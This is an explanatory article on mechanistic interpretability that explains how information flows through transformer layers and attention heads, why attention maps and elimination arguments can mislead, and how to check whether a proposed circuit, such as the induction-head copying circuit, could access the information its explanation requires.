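# Checking circuit explanations against the information each component can access

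## How information moves through a transformer

A circuit explanation says which parts of a neural network produce some behaviour and what each part contributes. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, have proposed such explanations for how language models copy repeated text, compare two numbers, or work out who in a sentence received the drink. Experiments can test these explanations, but some checks need no experiment because the network's design determines which parts can receive information from which others.

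One claim about copying is that, in a text of the form [A][B]...[A], a component called an attention head works at the second [A], finds [B] and predicts that it comes next. Here A and B stand for any two tokens (words or pieces of words). *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) uses the example "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", where heads of this kind push the model towards "sat on the mat". The claim as stated leaves out a step. Knowing how a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, passes information around is enough to find it.

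### Positions and the residual stream

A transformer gives every token in its input a position, and for each position it keeps a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. At the start this vector holds an embedding, which is a learned code for the token at that position, and in some models a code for the position as well. Every layer then reads the vector and adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream, and most later work has kept the name. For position $i$ after layer $\ell$,

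$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{0} + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_{k,i} + \text{MLP}_{k,i}\right),$$

or in words, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe it, the embedding plus everything that the attention heads and MLP layers have written there so far. At the end the model multiplies the vector at the last position by one more matrix, the unembedding, and gets a score for every token in its vocabulary.

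Because layers only add to the vectors, whatever an early layer writes stays available to all later layers unless some component cancels it by writing its negative. So deep in the network, the vector at "mat" can hold a lot of information unrelated to that word.

Two kinds of component, MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers and attention heads, add to the vector at each position. An MLP layer processes each position separately. It expands the vector, applies a nonlinear function, shrinks it again and writes the result back to the same position. As *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Li, Benna and colleagues, 2024) explains, an attention head that writes to position $i$ reads from every position up to and including $i$, while an MLP layer reads only from $i$. Layer normalisation, which rescales the vector before a component reads it, also stays within one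 position. Information can therefore move between positions only through attention heads.

Elhage and colleagues describe a model with no layers. It maps the current token straight to a prediction, so the best it can do is learn which token usually follows which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Adding MLP layers without attention would not help it copy from earlier text, because it would still have access only to the current token.

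### What an attention head computes

A head makes three smaller vectors from the residual stream. At the position it writes to, it computes a query. At every position it may read from, it computes a key and a value. The dot product of the query with a key gives a score for that key's position, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the head's output at position $i$ as

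$$\text{out}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O .$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$. The matrix $W_V$ turns the vector at $j$ into a value, and $W_O$ turns that value into a vector the head can add to the residual stream. The head's output is thus a weighted average of transformed vectors. If a head puts 0.9 of its weight on "sat" and 0.1 on "mat", its output is 0.9 times the transformed vector from "sat" plus 0.1 times the one from "mat".

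Elhage and colleagues split this formula into two computations. The query-key part produces the weights $a_{ij}$, which determine where the head reads. The value-output part, $W_V W_O$, determines what the head moves once those weights are fixed. To show that the two can be studied separately, they suggest running a model once to record its attention weights, then again with those weights frozen. In a model built only from attention layers, the second run's output scores are a linear function of the input tokens, because the frozen weights already fix where each head reads.

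The split also limits what a head can do. The value at position $j$ depends only on the vector at $j$, so the position reading it affects only how much of it arrives. Elhage and colleagues found mistakes that follow from this in models with a single attention layer. Suppose a head reads back to "keep" both from "in", where the right continuation is "mind", and from "at", where it is "bay". The head sends the same value in both cases, so if it raises the probability of "keep in mind" and "keep at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep in bay" and "keep at mind".

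The attention weight between two positions also depends on the rest of the readable text. The weights sum to one, so a strong match at one position reduces the weight on all the others.

Current models vary this design. Barez and colleagues mention grouped-query attention in Llama 3, where several heads share their keys and values, and mixture-of-experts layers in DeepSeek-V3, where each vector passes through a few of many alternative MLPs. Neither change adds a new way for information to move between positions.

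### The causal mask and the order of layers

The sum above runs over $j \le i$ because the causal mask lets each position read only from itself and earlier positions. Without the mask, a model in training could read the next token it is supposed to predict. In [A][B]...[A], the vector at [B] therefore never holds information from the second [A], however many layers the model has.

The order of the layers also limits which components can receive information from which others. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) describes this order for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. A head takes input from all components in earlier layers. An MLP layer takes input from those components and the heads in its own layer. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so none of them can use another's output.

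This is enough to find the gap in the claim about copying. If the head is in the first layer, its query at the second [A] comes from the token A and its key at [B] comes from the token B, and nothing in that key shows that A came just before. In the sentence about the cat, a first-layer head at the second "cat" could match the first "cat", but then it would copy "cat". It could not single out "sat" unless repeats always came at the same distance. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) explains that B and the second A "initially have no shared information". An earlier component first has to bring A's identity to the position of [B], which is also why, as Olsson and colleagues note, heads of this kind do not occur in one-layer models.

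### Three ways for one head to feed another

An earlier head writes its output into the residual stream, and a later head can read that output through its key, query or value. Elhage and colleagues call these three cases K-composition, Q-composition and V-composition.

K-composition can supply the missing step. At every position, a head in the first layer attends to the previous position and copies the token there. At "sat" it writes, in effect, "the previous token was *cat*". A head in the second layer, called an induction head, then forms a query from the second "cat", matches it against the key at "sat", and copies "sat" as its value. In this version, every component has access to the information it needs, but only experiments can show whether trained models work this way.

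With Q-composition, the model reaches the same prediction by another method. An earlier head, working at the second "cat", finds the first "cat" and copies its position, which is position 2. The later head uses this in its query to look for position 3. This requires a head to copy a position code. As the Alignment Forum walkthrough *induction heads illustrated* points out, some models add position codes only to the inputs of queries and keys, not values. In those models, position can influence where a head attends, but no head can copy a position code elsewhere, so this method doesn't work. (A model might in principle work out positions again for itself, but the walkthrough reports no known evidence that this happens.) The small models that Elhage and colleagues studied have this design.

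V-composition changes the information a later head moves without changing that head's attention weights. If one head copies information from the previous token, and a head in a later layer does the same, the pair carries information from two tokens back, although neither head attends that far. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head, and its attention pattern is the product of the two heads' patterns.

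Two heads in the right order don't necessarily interact. A head typically works with 64 or 128 dimensions of a residual stream that may have thousands, so a later head can easily miss what an earlier one wrote. Elhage and colleagues estimated the interaction from the weights alone. They multiplied the matrix through which the first head writes by the matrix through which the second reads, and compared the size of the product with the sizes of its factors. In their two-layer model, the only notable interaction this showed at first was K-composition with a single earlier head. After they fixed a bug in their code, the corrected figure kept that link but also showed two of the induction heads drawing on another head, which attends to the last several tokens, so the two-head account was slightly too simple even for a two-layer model.

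*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes an attention head in Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic model, that attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated remark about having had a real laugh, with a weight of 0.87. The text was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had attended from "a" back to the name of a Zambian nonprofit and written Zambia-related features at "a". The later head's key picked up these features, which the word "a" alone would not supply. The later head seems to respond to places that do not belong together. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08, while the median across the other 51 African countries they tried was 0.27. The swap is good evidence that the country in the query matters. The evidence for the earlier head's role is weaker, because the researchers relied on where it attends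 and what it writes rather than removing its output and measuring the change in weight.

### What a circuit explanation claims

A circuit is usually defined as part of a graph of the model. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), the nodes are attention heads and MLP layers, and the edges are flows of information through the residual stream. Other work uses single neurons or learned features as nodes. A circuit is a sparse subgraph responsible for a given behaviour, and a circuit explanation also says what information travels along each edge. The copying circuit has two components, a previous-token head and an induction head. The edge from the previous-token head's output to the induction head's key carries the identity of the preceding token. The edge from the induction head to the model's output carries the identity of B, the token to be copied.

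Automatic methods can find a circuit's components and connections. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) describes the common method, which scores every edge and then keeps the smallest set of top-ranked edges that preserves the behaviour to a chosen degree, generally 80 percent or more. The resulting subgraph doesn't show what the edges carry. A researcher then has to work that out, and this is the step where it is easiest to assign a component a role that requires information it doesn't have.

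Two kinds of intervention are common in testing such explanations. In the example used here, the reference input is "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" and the counterfactual input is "The cat slept on the mat. The cat". A model that copies should continue with "sat" after the first and "slept" after the second.

Ablation replaces a component's output with zero, an average, or its value on another input, then runs the rest of the model as usual. If replacing the induction head's output makes "sat" much less likely, the model's prediction depended on that head.

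Activation patching copies an internal value from a run on one input into a run on another. If patching the induction head's output from the "slept" run into the "sat" run makes the model predict "slept", that output carries at least some of the information that distinguishes the two texts.

### Reach, presence and use

Three questions about a component are easy to confuse: whether a piece of information can reach it, whether the information is present there, and whether the component uses it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that earlier researchers were tempted to conclude that a network computed with some information because they could recover it from the network's internal state.

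Whether information from a token can reach a component depends on the wiring, so checking it doesn't require running the model. The causal mask and layer order determine which paths exist in the full model, and the listed connections determine which exist in a claimed circuit. If there is no path, the component cannot receive information from that token. Finding a path is only weak evidence that it does, because a deep model has some path from almost any earlier token to almost any later component.

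Presence concerns the vector that a model actually computes on a given input. Researchers usually test for it with a probe, a small classifier trained to read the information off the vector. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, gave models prompts with a line such as "KEY1 = [apple]", then filler, then "KEY2 = [banana]", then more filler, and asked for KEY1. Qwen2.5-3B did badly with 256 tokens in each stretch of filler. Yet on trials where it named the wrong word, a probe on the final layer's residual stream recovered the right one 74 percent of the time, compared with about 2 percent by chance.

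A probe can also succeed because of ordinary word statistics. After "The cat", "sat" is more likely than "flew", even for a model that wasn't given the earlier sentence. Olsson and colleagues avoid this problem by defining induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, where those statistics don't help.

An intervention is needed to show that a model uses information, since the model may not use what a probe detects and may use what a probe largely misses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports both cases in vision transformers that count objects, where the tokens are pieces of an image. In the middle layers, patching the tokens on the objects changed the model's answer, though probes found little information about the count there. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from those tokens, but patching them no longer changed the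 answer. Intervening only where probes succeeded would therefore have missed the effect in the middle layers.

An intervention can show that a component matters without showing what it does. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) set the output of every induction head to zero while models predicted artificial token sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters dropped to chance, and a model with 3 billion did much worse than before but stayed above chance. Zeroing the same number of other heads, chosen at random, made little difference. The induction heads almost certainly matter for the task, but the result fits K-composition and Q-composition equally well. Hu and colleagues call this the difference between causal relevance and causal role.

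To show that a component uses a piece of information, researchers must change only that information at its input and check whether the component's contribution to the behaviour changes. For the induction head, this would mean changing the information about the previous token in its key at "sat" while leaving its query and values unchanged.

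## What attention maps and elimination can and cannot show

Researchers usually propose a circuit well before they run an experiment that specific. They look at an attention map, a grid showing how much weight a head gives to each position, and assume the head gets its information from the positions with the most weight. Or they list the components that might do some job, rule out all but one, and conclude that the remaining one does it. Both methods are quick and often identify the right component, but they rely on assumptions that people rarely state and that fail fairly often in real models.

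### From attention weight to information moved

Written out, the argument from an attention map goes like this:

1. A head working at position $i$ gives most of its weight to position X.
2. The position with the most weight contributes the most to the head's output.
3. What arrives from X is information about the token at X.
4. So the head moves information about the token at X to position $i$.

The map only shows that the weight is large. A large weight can still make a small contribution, because the head multiplies each weight by a value vector, and these vectors differ in size. Suppose a head reads from two positions and, for simplicity, each value is a single number. The first position has a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0.1, so it contributes 0.09. The second has a weight of 0.1 and a value of 5, so it contributes 0.5. The second link would look faint on the map, yet it supplies about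 85 percent of the output.

In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) found something similar in BERT, an earlier Google model whose heads can read in both directions. Other researchers had noticed that BERT's heads gave large weights to the marker that separates two passages, and that changing those weights hardly affected the model's predictions. Using 992 extracts from Wikipedia, Kobayashi and colleagues measured the length of each weighted vector instead of the weight alone. For the separator, larger weights tended to go with shorter vectors (a rank correlation of −0.69), so the marker contributed little. For ordinary tokens, the two were almost unrelated (−0.06).

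Current language models often put a lot of attention on the first token of a text, whatever that token is. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. In *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) found that the sink's value vector was typically 0.05 to 0.30 times as long as the others in the same head, across five models from the LLaMA, Gemma and Mistral families. Sinks also occur among the pieces of an image. In some vision-language models, according to *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026), they took 29 to 77 percent of the attention within the image but supplied only 3 to 16 percent of the size of the output.

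Length is not enough either, because two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, therefore measure a token's contribution with three factors. If $v_j = x_j W_V W_O$ is the transformed vector from position $j$ and $o_i$ is the output at position $i$, the contribution is

$$c_{ij} = a_{ij} \cdot \frac{\lVert v_j \rVert}{\lVert o_i \rVert} \cdot \cos(o_i, v_j),$$

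that is, the attention weight, times the relative length of the vector, times how closely it points in the direction of the output. The contributions add up to one, and a token that works against the output has a negative one. In Llama-3.1-8B, attention weight alone explained 5.5 percent of the variation in contributions across all tokens. Without the first token it explained 44.9 percent, and weight and direction together explained 83.4 percent. So for most tokens the weight is a real clue, but it leaves out more than half of the picture.

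Cunningham and Cirone also tested their measure by intervening in four models. They chose tokens using different measures, set those tokens' value vectors to zero, and recorded how much worse each model predicted text. Contribution weights were the best guide to which tokens could be removed with little harm, and raw attention weights were the worst. They left out sinks because deleting them does disproportionate damage.

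A small contribution can still matter. When Cunningham and Cirone shrank the first token's value vector towards zero, Llama's predictions got steadily worse. The vector is short, but it points slightly away from the other value vectors. Cunningham and Cirone suggest that it cancels some of the noise that would otherwise build up from many small attention weights.

Even a large contribution from position X may not carry information about the token at X, because an earlier head may have written something else there. This apparently happened at the word "a" in the Ivory Coast example. Someone looking only at the attention map could wrongly conclude that the model used the article itself to respond to "Ivory".

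### The dispute over attention as explanation

This problem is older than circuit research. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied text classifiers that passed each document through a recurrent network, which reads words in order, and then through one attention layer. For a scathing film review, the attention weights highlighted the word "waste". Jain and Wallace built a very different set of weights that highlighted "was" and produced essentially the same score. They argued that neither set can be *the* reason for the verdict, because both lead to it. Randomly shuffling the weights also changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

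Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false. Jain and Wallace had imposed their alternative weights on a finished model, one text at a time, without showing that any trained model would produce them. Some of the tasks also hardly needed attention. On one news dataset, a model with equal weights on every word scored 0.960, against 0.964 with learned weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter then gave the learned weights to a simpler classifier that looks at each word separately. On film reviews, this classifier scored 0.905 with the learned weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from a model trained to attend differently. On one of the four datasets, though, those last weights did as well as the learned ones. So learned weights usually carry information about which words matter, even if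 they are a poor account of how a particular model reached its answer.

Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with a standard measure of how much each word affects the output. On film reviews, the correlation was about 0.37 for a recurrent network, whose vector for each word also reflects the surrounding words, and about 0.65 for a simpler network without this mixing. The two networks differ in other ways too, but the gap is what one would expect if attention maps mislead partly because information mixes between positions, which also happens extensively in transformers.

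Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tested whether models that predict the next token improve when they attend more to articles, prepositions and punctuation. They had evidence that these tokens help some models keep track of earlier text. If attention to the tokens is what helps, more attention should help more. In every head and layer, they added a constant to the tokens' scores before the softmax, which raised attention to them by 16 to 24 percent. GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B showed no significant improvement. LLaMA-3.2-3B seemed to get worse, though this rests on only two runs. OPT-1.3B improved slightly at short distances and worsened slightly at long ones, for a net effect of about zero.

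The increase was small in absolute terms (in OPT-1.3B the average weight rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131), and Dangal and Shakya verified it only for tokens five positions back, though most of the distances they tested were longer. They also applied the push to every head at once, so the result is weak evidence about whether one particular head's attention matters. They argue further that the rate at which attention falls with distance does not predict how well a model retrieves facts, but their best comparison doesn't support this, because OPT-1.3B retrieved better than LLaMA-3.2-1B and its attention also fell off less. The experiment does show that average attention to a kind of token is a poor guide to how much the model would gain from attending to it more.

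### Arguments by elimination

The second common argument has the form "something must do this job, A and B do not, so C does". This is logically valid, but it fails when the list of candidates is incomplete, when A or B does play a part, or when several components share the job.

An incomplete list often results from describing the job wrongly. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) asked Claude Haiku 3.5 whether the colour of a banana is yellow. It answered yes, and when they replaced "yellow" with "red" it answered no. They expected the model to work out the colour of a banana first and then compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of that. They found one group of heads that attends from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and another group that does so when they don't.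 Weakening a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one at the query input of these heads was enough to change the answer from yes to no.

A researcher who started from the expected account would look for the component that retrieves the banana's colour. If the model has no such step, every candidate is wrong, and elimination would lead the researcher to attribute the retrieval to whichever one they tested last.

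Excluding A and B is also harder than it looks. If the researcher excludes A because it barely attends to the relevant token, A may still be the main source, as in the example with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. If the researcher removes A and the behaviour continues, A may still have been producing it. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, point out that when two components do the same thing, removing either one has little effect and removing both has a large one. Self-repair, where later components make up for a missing one, also reduces the effect of removing a single component.

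Several components may also share the job. According to *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), language models recall facts through several mechanisms whose contributions add up to the right answer, though none is sufficient alone. Suppose A, B and C each add one point to the score of the right answer, which needs three points to win. A researcher tests A and B separately, finds that each fails alone, and concludes that C is responsible. Removing C then makes the model get the answer wrong, which seems to confirm the conclusion, but removing A or B would have had the same effect.

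An elimination argument also doesn't show that C has access to the information the job requires. In the copying example, a first-layer head could not do the job even if a researcher had thoroughly ruled out everything else.

### A memory look-up in a toy model

Two June 2026 blog posts on the site queelius, *Attention Is a Learned Pointer Dereference* and *Attention Weight Is Not Information Flow*, give an example of an attention map that is right at one size and useless at the next. The model is a toy, and the author's page for the accompanying book, *inductive biases*, presents the work as teaching material, not new research.

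The model reads a string of memory bits followed by an address, and has to output the bit stored at that address. If it can't look up the bit, it can only guess. For example, if the memory is 0, 1, 1, 0 and the address is 10 (binary for two), the right output is 1, the bit in cell two, counting from zero.

With a small memory, a transformer with two attention layers learned the task, and its attention maps were easy to read. One layer gathered the bits of the address in one place. In the next, a head at the output position put almost all its weight on the addressed cell. (One layer is not enough, because the query at the last position would have to find the cell before the rest of the address had reached it.)

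With a larger memory, the two-layer model got stuck slightly above chance, and neither widening it nor training it longer helped. Adding a third layer, with the same width and amount of training, solved the task, but the attention maps were no longer readable. For most addresses, the final query put little attention on the correct cell.

Flipping the bit in the addressed cell changed the output to the new value about 99.5 percent of the time, while flipping any other bit changed the output about 0.5 percent of the time. So the output depends almost entirely on the addressed cell. A researcher with only the maps might have concluded that the model got the answers right some other way or wasn't looking anything up, but this result rules that out. The test is strong evidence about what the model computes, but it doesn't involve the model's internals, so it doesn't show how the model computes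 it.

The data refuted two proposed explanations. The first was that a particular layer refines a look-up that the earlier layers begin. This was a natural guess because the model fails with two layers and succeeds with three, which suggests that the extra layer supplies the missing step. That reasoning is close to an argument by elimination. The second explanation was that the heads divide the memory addresses among themselves.

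Activation patching recovered part of the mechanism. The author ran the model once on the original input and once with the addressed bit flipped. During the flipped run, the author put back the original residual stream at one layer and one position at a time, and noted where this restored the original answer. The bit's value travelled from the addressed cell towards the output position over the course of the layers, a route the maps had not shown.

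Patching a whole vector replaces everything at that position. This does little harm here, because the two inputs differ in a single bit, so every difference between the two runs must come from that bit. But the address is the same in both runs, so the experiment can trace the stored bit but cannot show how the address selects the cell. Testing that would require keeping the memory fixed and changing the address. The author accordingly describes the selection less precisely, saying that the extra layer helps to assemble the query in several stages and that the look-up is spread over several heads and layers.

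### Why a head attends where it does

An attention map shows where a head reads from, but not why a query matches one cell rather than another, even when the map is corrected for the size and direction of the values. The match depends on the query and the key, and Kamath and colleagues developed a method for decomposing them.

Their method starts from features, which are directions in the residual stream that often have a recognisable meaning, such as "name of an aunt or uncle". A sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained for the purpose, rewrites each vector approximately as a sum of a few features. Leaving out scaling and position, a head's score for reading from $j$ to $i$ is $x_i W_Q W_K^\top x_j^\top$. If $x_i$ is a sum of features $f_a$ and $x_j$ a sum of features $g_b$, the score splits into one term for every pair:

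$$x_i W_Q W_K^\top x_j^\top \approx \sum_{a,b} f_a W_Q W_K^\top g_b^\top .$$

Kamath and colleagues call these terms query-key attributions. A large positive term means that a feature at the reading position and a feature at the position it reads from together raise the score. The full sum also includes terms for constant offsets and for whatever the autoencoder did not capture.

The researchers tried this on the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude Haiku 3.5 continues with "Sally". Their earlier tracing method had found a strong connection from the first "Sally" to the prediction, which meant only that the model predicted "Sally" because it attended to "Sally". The attributions showed that the heads responsible attended there because they matched names in general and, separately, names of aunts and uncles. Matching an aunt's name requires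 information from the word before "Sally". The researchers traced this information to other heads that, at "Sally", attend to a title before a first name and copy over the information that the title was "Aunt". This is the same K-composition as in the copying circuit, but with meanings instead of exact tokens.

To test the account, they removed the aunt-or-uncle feature of "Sally" from the keys of the heads in question and left their values unchanged. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. This is close to the experiment needed to test a claim about use, because it changes one piece of information at one input. It also shows that changing attention can have a large effect when the change targets the right heads, whereas Dangal and Shakya intervened on all of them.

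The researchers had to alter many heads, though, between 3 and 10 percent of all those in the model. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, they needed to alter fewer than half as many, so they suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", a later one starts to. Someone who tested these heads one at a time might therefore have excluded them all.

In another example, the model had to choose the year the Second World War ended from 1776 (A), 1945 (B) and 1865 (C). It chose B. The older method again gave a circular account, in which the model answered B because it attended to "B". The attributions pointed to a "correct answer" feature on the tokens of option B. The heads that carried the letter to the output tended to attend to this feature in general, and more strongly when the text called for a multiple-choice answer. The researchers then weakened the feature on option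 B and, in some runs, added it to option A or C. The effects on the model's answer supported their account.

The method explains how the model finds the option marked as correct, but only partly explains how the model comes to mark 1945 as correct. Features for the end of the war, on the question's tokens, seem to combine with features for 1945. The rest can't be traced because it lies in the part of the vectors that the autoencoder could not reconstruct.

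Kamath and colleagues describe other limits. Their attributions explain the score for one position, but the attention weight also depends on the scores of all the other positions, so a full explanation must also cover why the head did not attend elsewhere. Their method also computes the terms that lower a score, but someone has to find the important ones by hand. Many models use rotary position codes, which rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on position, and this information never appears in the residual stream. The names they give to heads describe what those heads do on the text studied, and the heads may do something different on other text.

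Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) address the competition between positions directly in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. For a given head and pair of positions, their method removes contributions from earlier components one at a time, recalculating the head's weights over the whole text after each removal, until the weight between the two positions falls below a threshold. They count the removed contributions as the cause of the attention.

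Franco and colleagues studied GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to", which the model should complete with "Mary". One well-known head copies the recipient's name to the end of the sentence, whichever name comes first. The head appears to do the same thing every time on an attention map, but the information that led it to the name differed sharply with the order. When the recipient came second in the opening pair, the head relied on a signal that Franco and colleagues describe as marking the second item of a pair. When the recipient came first, that signal was of no use, and the head relied on more general cues about sentence structure. An explanation based on only one order would have predicted the head's output correctly for the other order but given the wrong reason for it.

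These descriptions of signals are tentative. Language models wrote them and judged how well they fitted, and only 63 percent of the signals in GPT-2 small and 31 percent in the larger Gemma-2 2B passed the test for having a recognisable meaning. The method also stops at MLP layers, so it can show that an MLP layer wrote a signal that directed a head's attention, but not what caused the layer to write it.

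## What information a component can reach

Attention maps and elimination don't show whether a component could have had the information its supposed role requires, but we can often work this out from the model's wiring.

### Drawing the paths

We can check access by drawing the computation as a graph. The graph has a node for each token, for the residual stream at each position after each layer, and for each query, key and value. An arrow from one node to another means that the model computes the second partly from the first. Each query, key and value has an arrow from the residual stream at its own position. A head's output at position $i$ has arrows from its query at $i$ and from its keys and values at positions up to $i$. A component's input has access to a token if a chain of arrows leads from the token to that input.

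For an ordinary transformer with a causal mask, this gives a short table.

| Input of a head | In the first layer | In any later layer |
|---|---|---|
| Query at position $i$ | token $i$ | tokens 1 to $i$ |
| Key or value at position $j$ | token $j$ | tokens 1 to $j$ |

Call the reachable tokens $t_R$ and all the others $t_{\text{rest}}$. A query $q$ is then a fixed function of $t_R$, $q = f(t_R)$, where the weights determine $f$. If two texts have the same tokens at the reachable positions, the query is the same in both, however much they differ elsewhere. It follows that

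$$I(q\,;\,t_{\text{rest}} \mid t_R) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. In words, someone who already knows the reachable tokens learns nothing more about the rest from the query.

The first position in a text is the extreme case, because it can attend only to itself, at every layer. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, ran Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B on eight prompts that began with the same start marker and then differed. At every layer they measured, the vector at the first position was identical in all eight prompts, while the vector at the second position varied. An attention sink on the first token therefore cannot hold a summary of the text, even though it receives so much attention. In a model without a start marker, such as Qwen2.5-3B, the sink can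 hold the first word of the text but nothing after it.

### The whole model and the claimed circuit

As the table shows, one attention layer is enough to give later components access to every earlier token. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, so in the last 11, an explanation passes the check if it says a head's query uses information from earlier in the text. In a deep model, the check on the full wiring therefore rules out little except explanations that need information from later tokens or need a first-layer head to combine tokens.

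A claimed circuit has far fewer connections than the full model. If an explanation lists one previous-token head that feeds the key of one induction head, then the key at "sat" has access only to "sat" and the token before it, "cat". The listed connections must supply all the information the circuit's components need, and most of the useful failures occur when they don't.

A component that fails the check in the full model cannot do the job as described. If it fails only in the circuit, the explanation is incomplete, but the components may still be right, with the missing information arriving by a route the explanation omits.

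Strictly, the output of a previous-token head at "sat" depends on every token up to and including "sat", because the head computes an attention score for each of them. The circuit has only the arrow from "cat" if the head puts nearly all its attention weight on the previous position whatever the tokens are. Showing that it does so requires separate evidence.

### The procedure

1. Write down what information the component needs and where it needs it: in its query, key or value, and at which position.
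2. List the tokens that determine this information. These are the tokens that someone would have to change in order to change it.
3. Trace the arrows back from that input to the tokens, using every connection in the model.
4. Trace them again, using only the connections in the explanation.
5. Compare both results with the list of needed tokens.
6. If a token is missing, look for another source of the same information before rejecting the explanation. The usual ones are word statistics and position.

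Passing the check shows only that the explanation is possible.

### Four explanations of copying

In "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the word "cat" is at positions 2 and 9 (counting the full stop) and "sat" is at position 3. The model has to predict "sat" at position 9. Here are four explanations that all sound reasonable.

*A first-layer head looks for the word that followed "cat".* A first-layer key at "sat" contains no information about the "cat" before it. Changing the first "cat" to "dog" therefore doesn't change the score between positions 9 and 3, although "sat" no longer follows "cat". The attention weight on "sat" may still change, because the softmax also includes the new word's score. But the ratio of the weight on "sat" to the weight on "on" stays the same, so the head cannot use the preceding "cat" to pick out "sat".

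Olsson and colleagues tested what happens when a model does have the missing path. They trained models in which each key was a learned mixture of the ordinary key and the one before it:

$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}.$$

Here $\sigma(\alpha)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. The key at "sat" now has access to "cat" even in the first layer. Ordinary one-layer models get little benefit from a longer context, but with this change they benefited much as deeper models do. Deeper models also improved earlier in training than usual. This is good evidence that the missing path limited the one-layer models, though it doesn't show that large models rely on the same mechanism.

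A head can't copy "sat" from the position of the first "cat" (position 2), because "sat" comes later in the text and the causal mask keeps it from reaching position 2 at any layer. If one run uses "sat" and another uses "slept", the vectors at position 2 are identical in both, so patching them from one run into the other changes nothing. A head can still read from position 2, as in Q-composition, but it gets the position of the first "cat", not the word after it.

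Attention heads in the same layer run in parallel, so their outputs can only be added together, and neither head can affect where the other attends. An explanation therefore cannot work if one head writes "the previous token was *cat*" at position 3 and another head in the same layer reads that information to copy "sat".

The LessWrong post *1 layer induction heads and some research* tested this with small models trained on repeating blocks of random tokens. The blocks were 16 to 48 tokens long, and the vocabulary had 256 tokens. With two parallel heads in one layer, the loss fell from about 5.7 to 2.8 and stayed there, which is roughly as good as guessing among 16 tokens. The best induction score, which measures attention to the token after the earlier occurrence, was only about 0.06. When the second head had access to the first head's output, the model learned induction without a full second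 layer. So the circuit needs two heads in sequence, usually but not necessarily in separate layers.

The parallel heads learned to copy whatever they attended to, but they had no precise way of finding the right position, so they spread their attention over positions about one block back. A commenter on the post pointed out that a model can continue strictly repeating blocks by working out their length, without matching any tokens, so the data alone don't require induction.

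In the K-composition circuit, an earlier head marks "sat" as preceded by "cat", and a later head attends to that mark. The later head's key lacks only information about the first "cat", which the earlier head supplies. The query and value need only the tokens at their own positions, so each component can access the information this explanation requires.

The check applies to tokens, which are not always words. Elhage and colleagues found one-layer heads that seem to do a limited form of induction on names such as "Ralph". The name is a single token when a space precedes it, but at the start of a paragraph, where there is no space, it splits into "R" and "alph". A head at "R" attends back to the earlier single-token name and makes "alph" more likely. The head needs no information from a neighbouring position because that one earlier token holds the complete name.

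### A memory look-up in one layer

The toy look-up task from the queelius posts is another case. With four memory cells and the address 10, the last position, where the model has to answer, holds only the second bit of the address. In a one-layer model, the query at that position has access to only that bit. The addresses 10 and 00 end in the same bit, so they produce the same query, and each memory cell gets the same score for both addresses. A head therefore cannot use this query to pick cell two for 10 and cell zero for 00.

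*Attention Is a Learned Pointer Dereference* gives a structural argument that rules out, in a one-layer model, a head that finds the cell by using the complete address. Its conclusion that one attention layer is not enough for the task goes too far, because a one-layer model might get the answer another way. For example, several heads could each copy one fixed position to the end of the text, and an MLP layer could then compute the answer from the copies.

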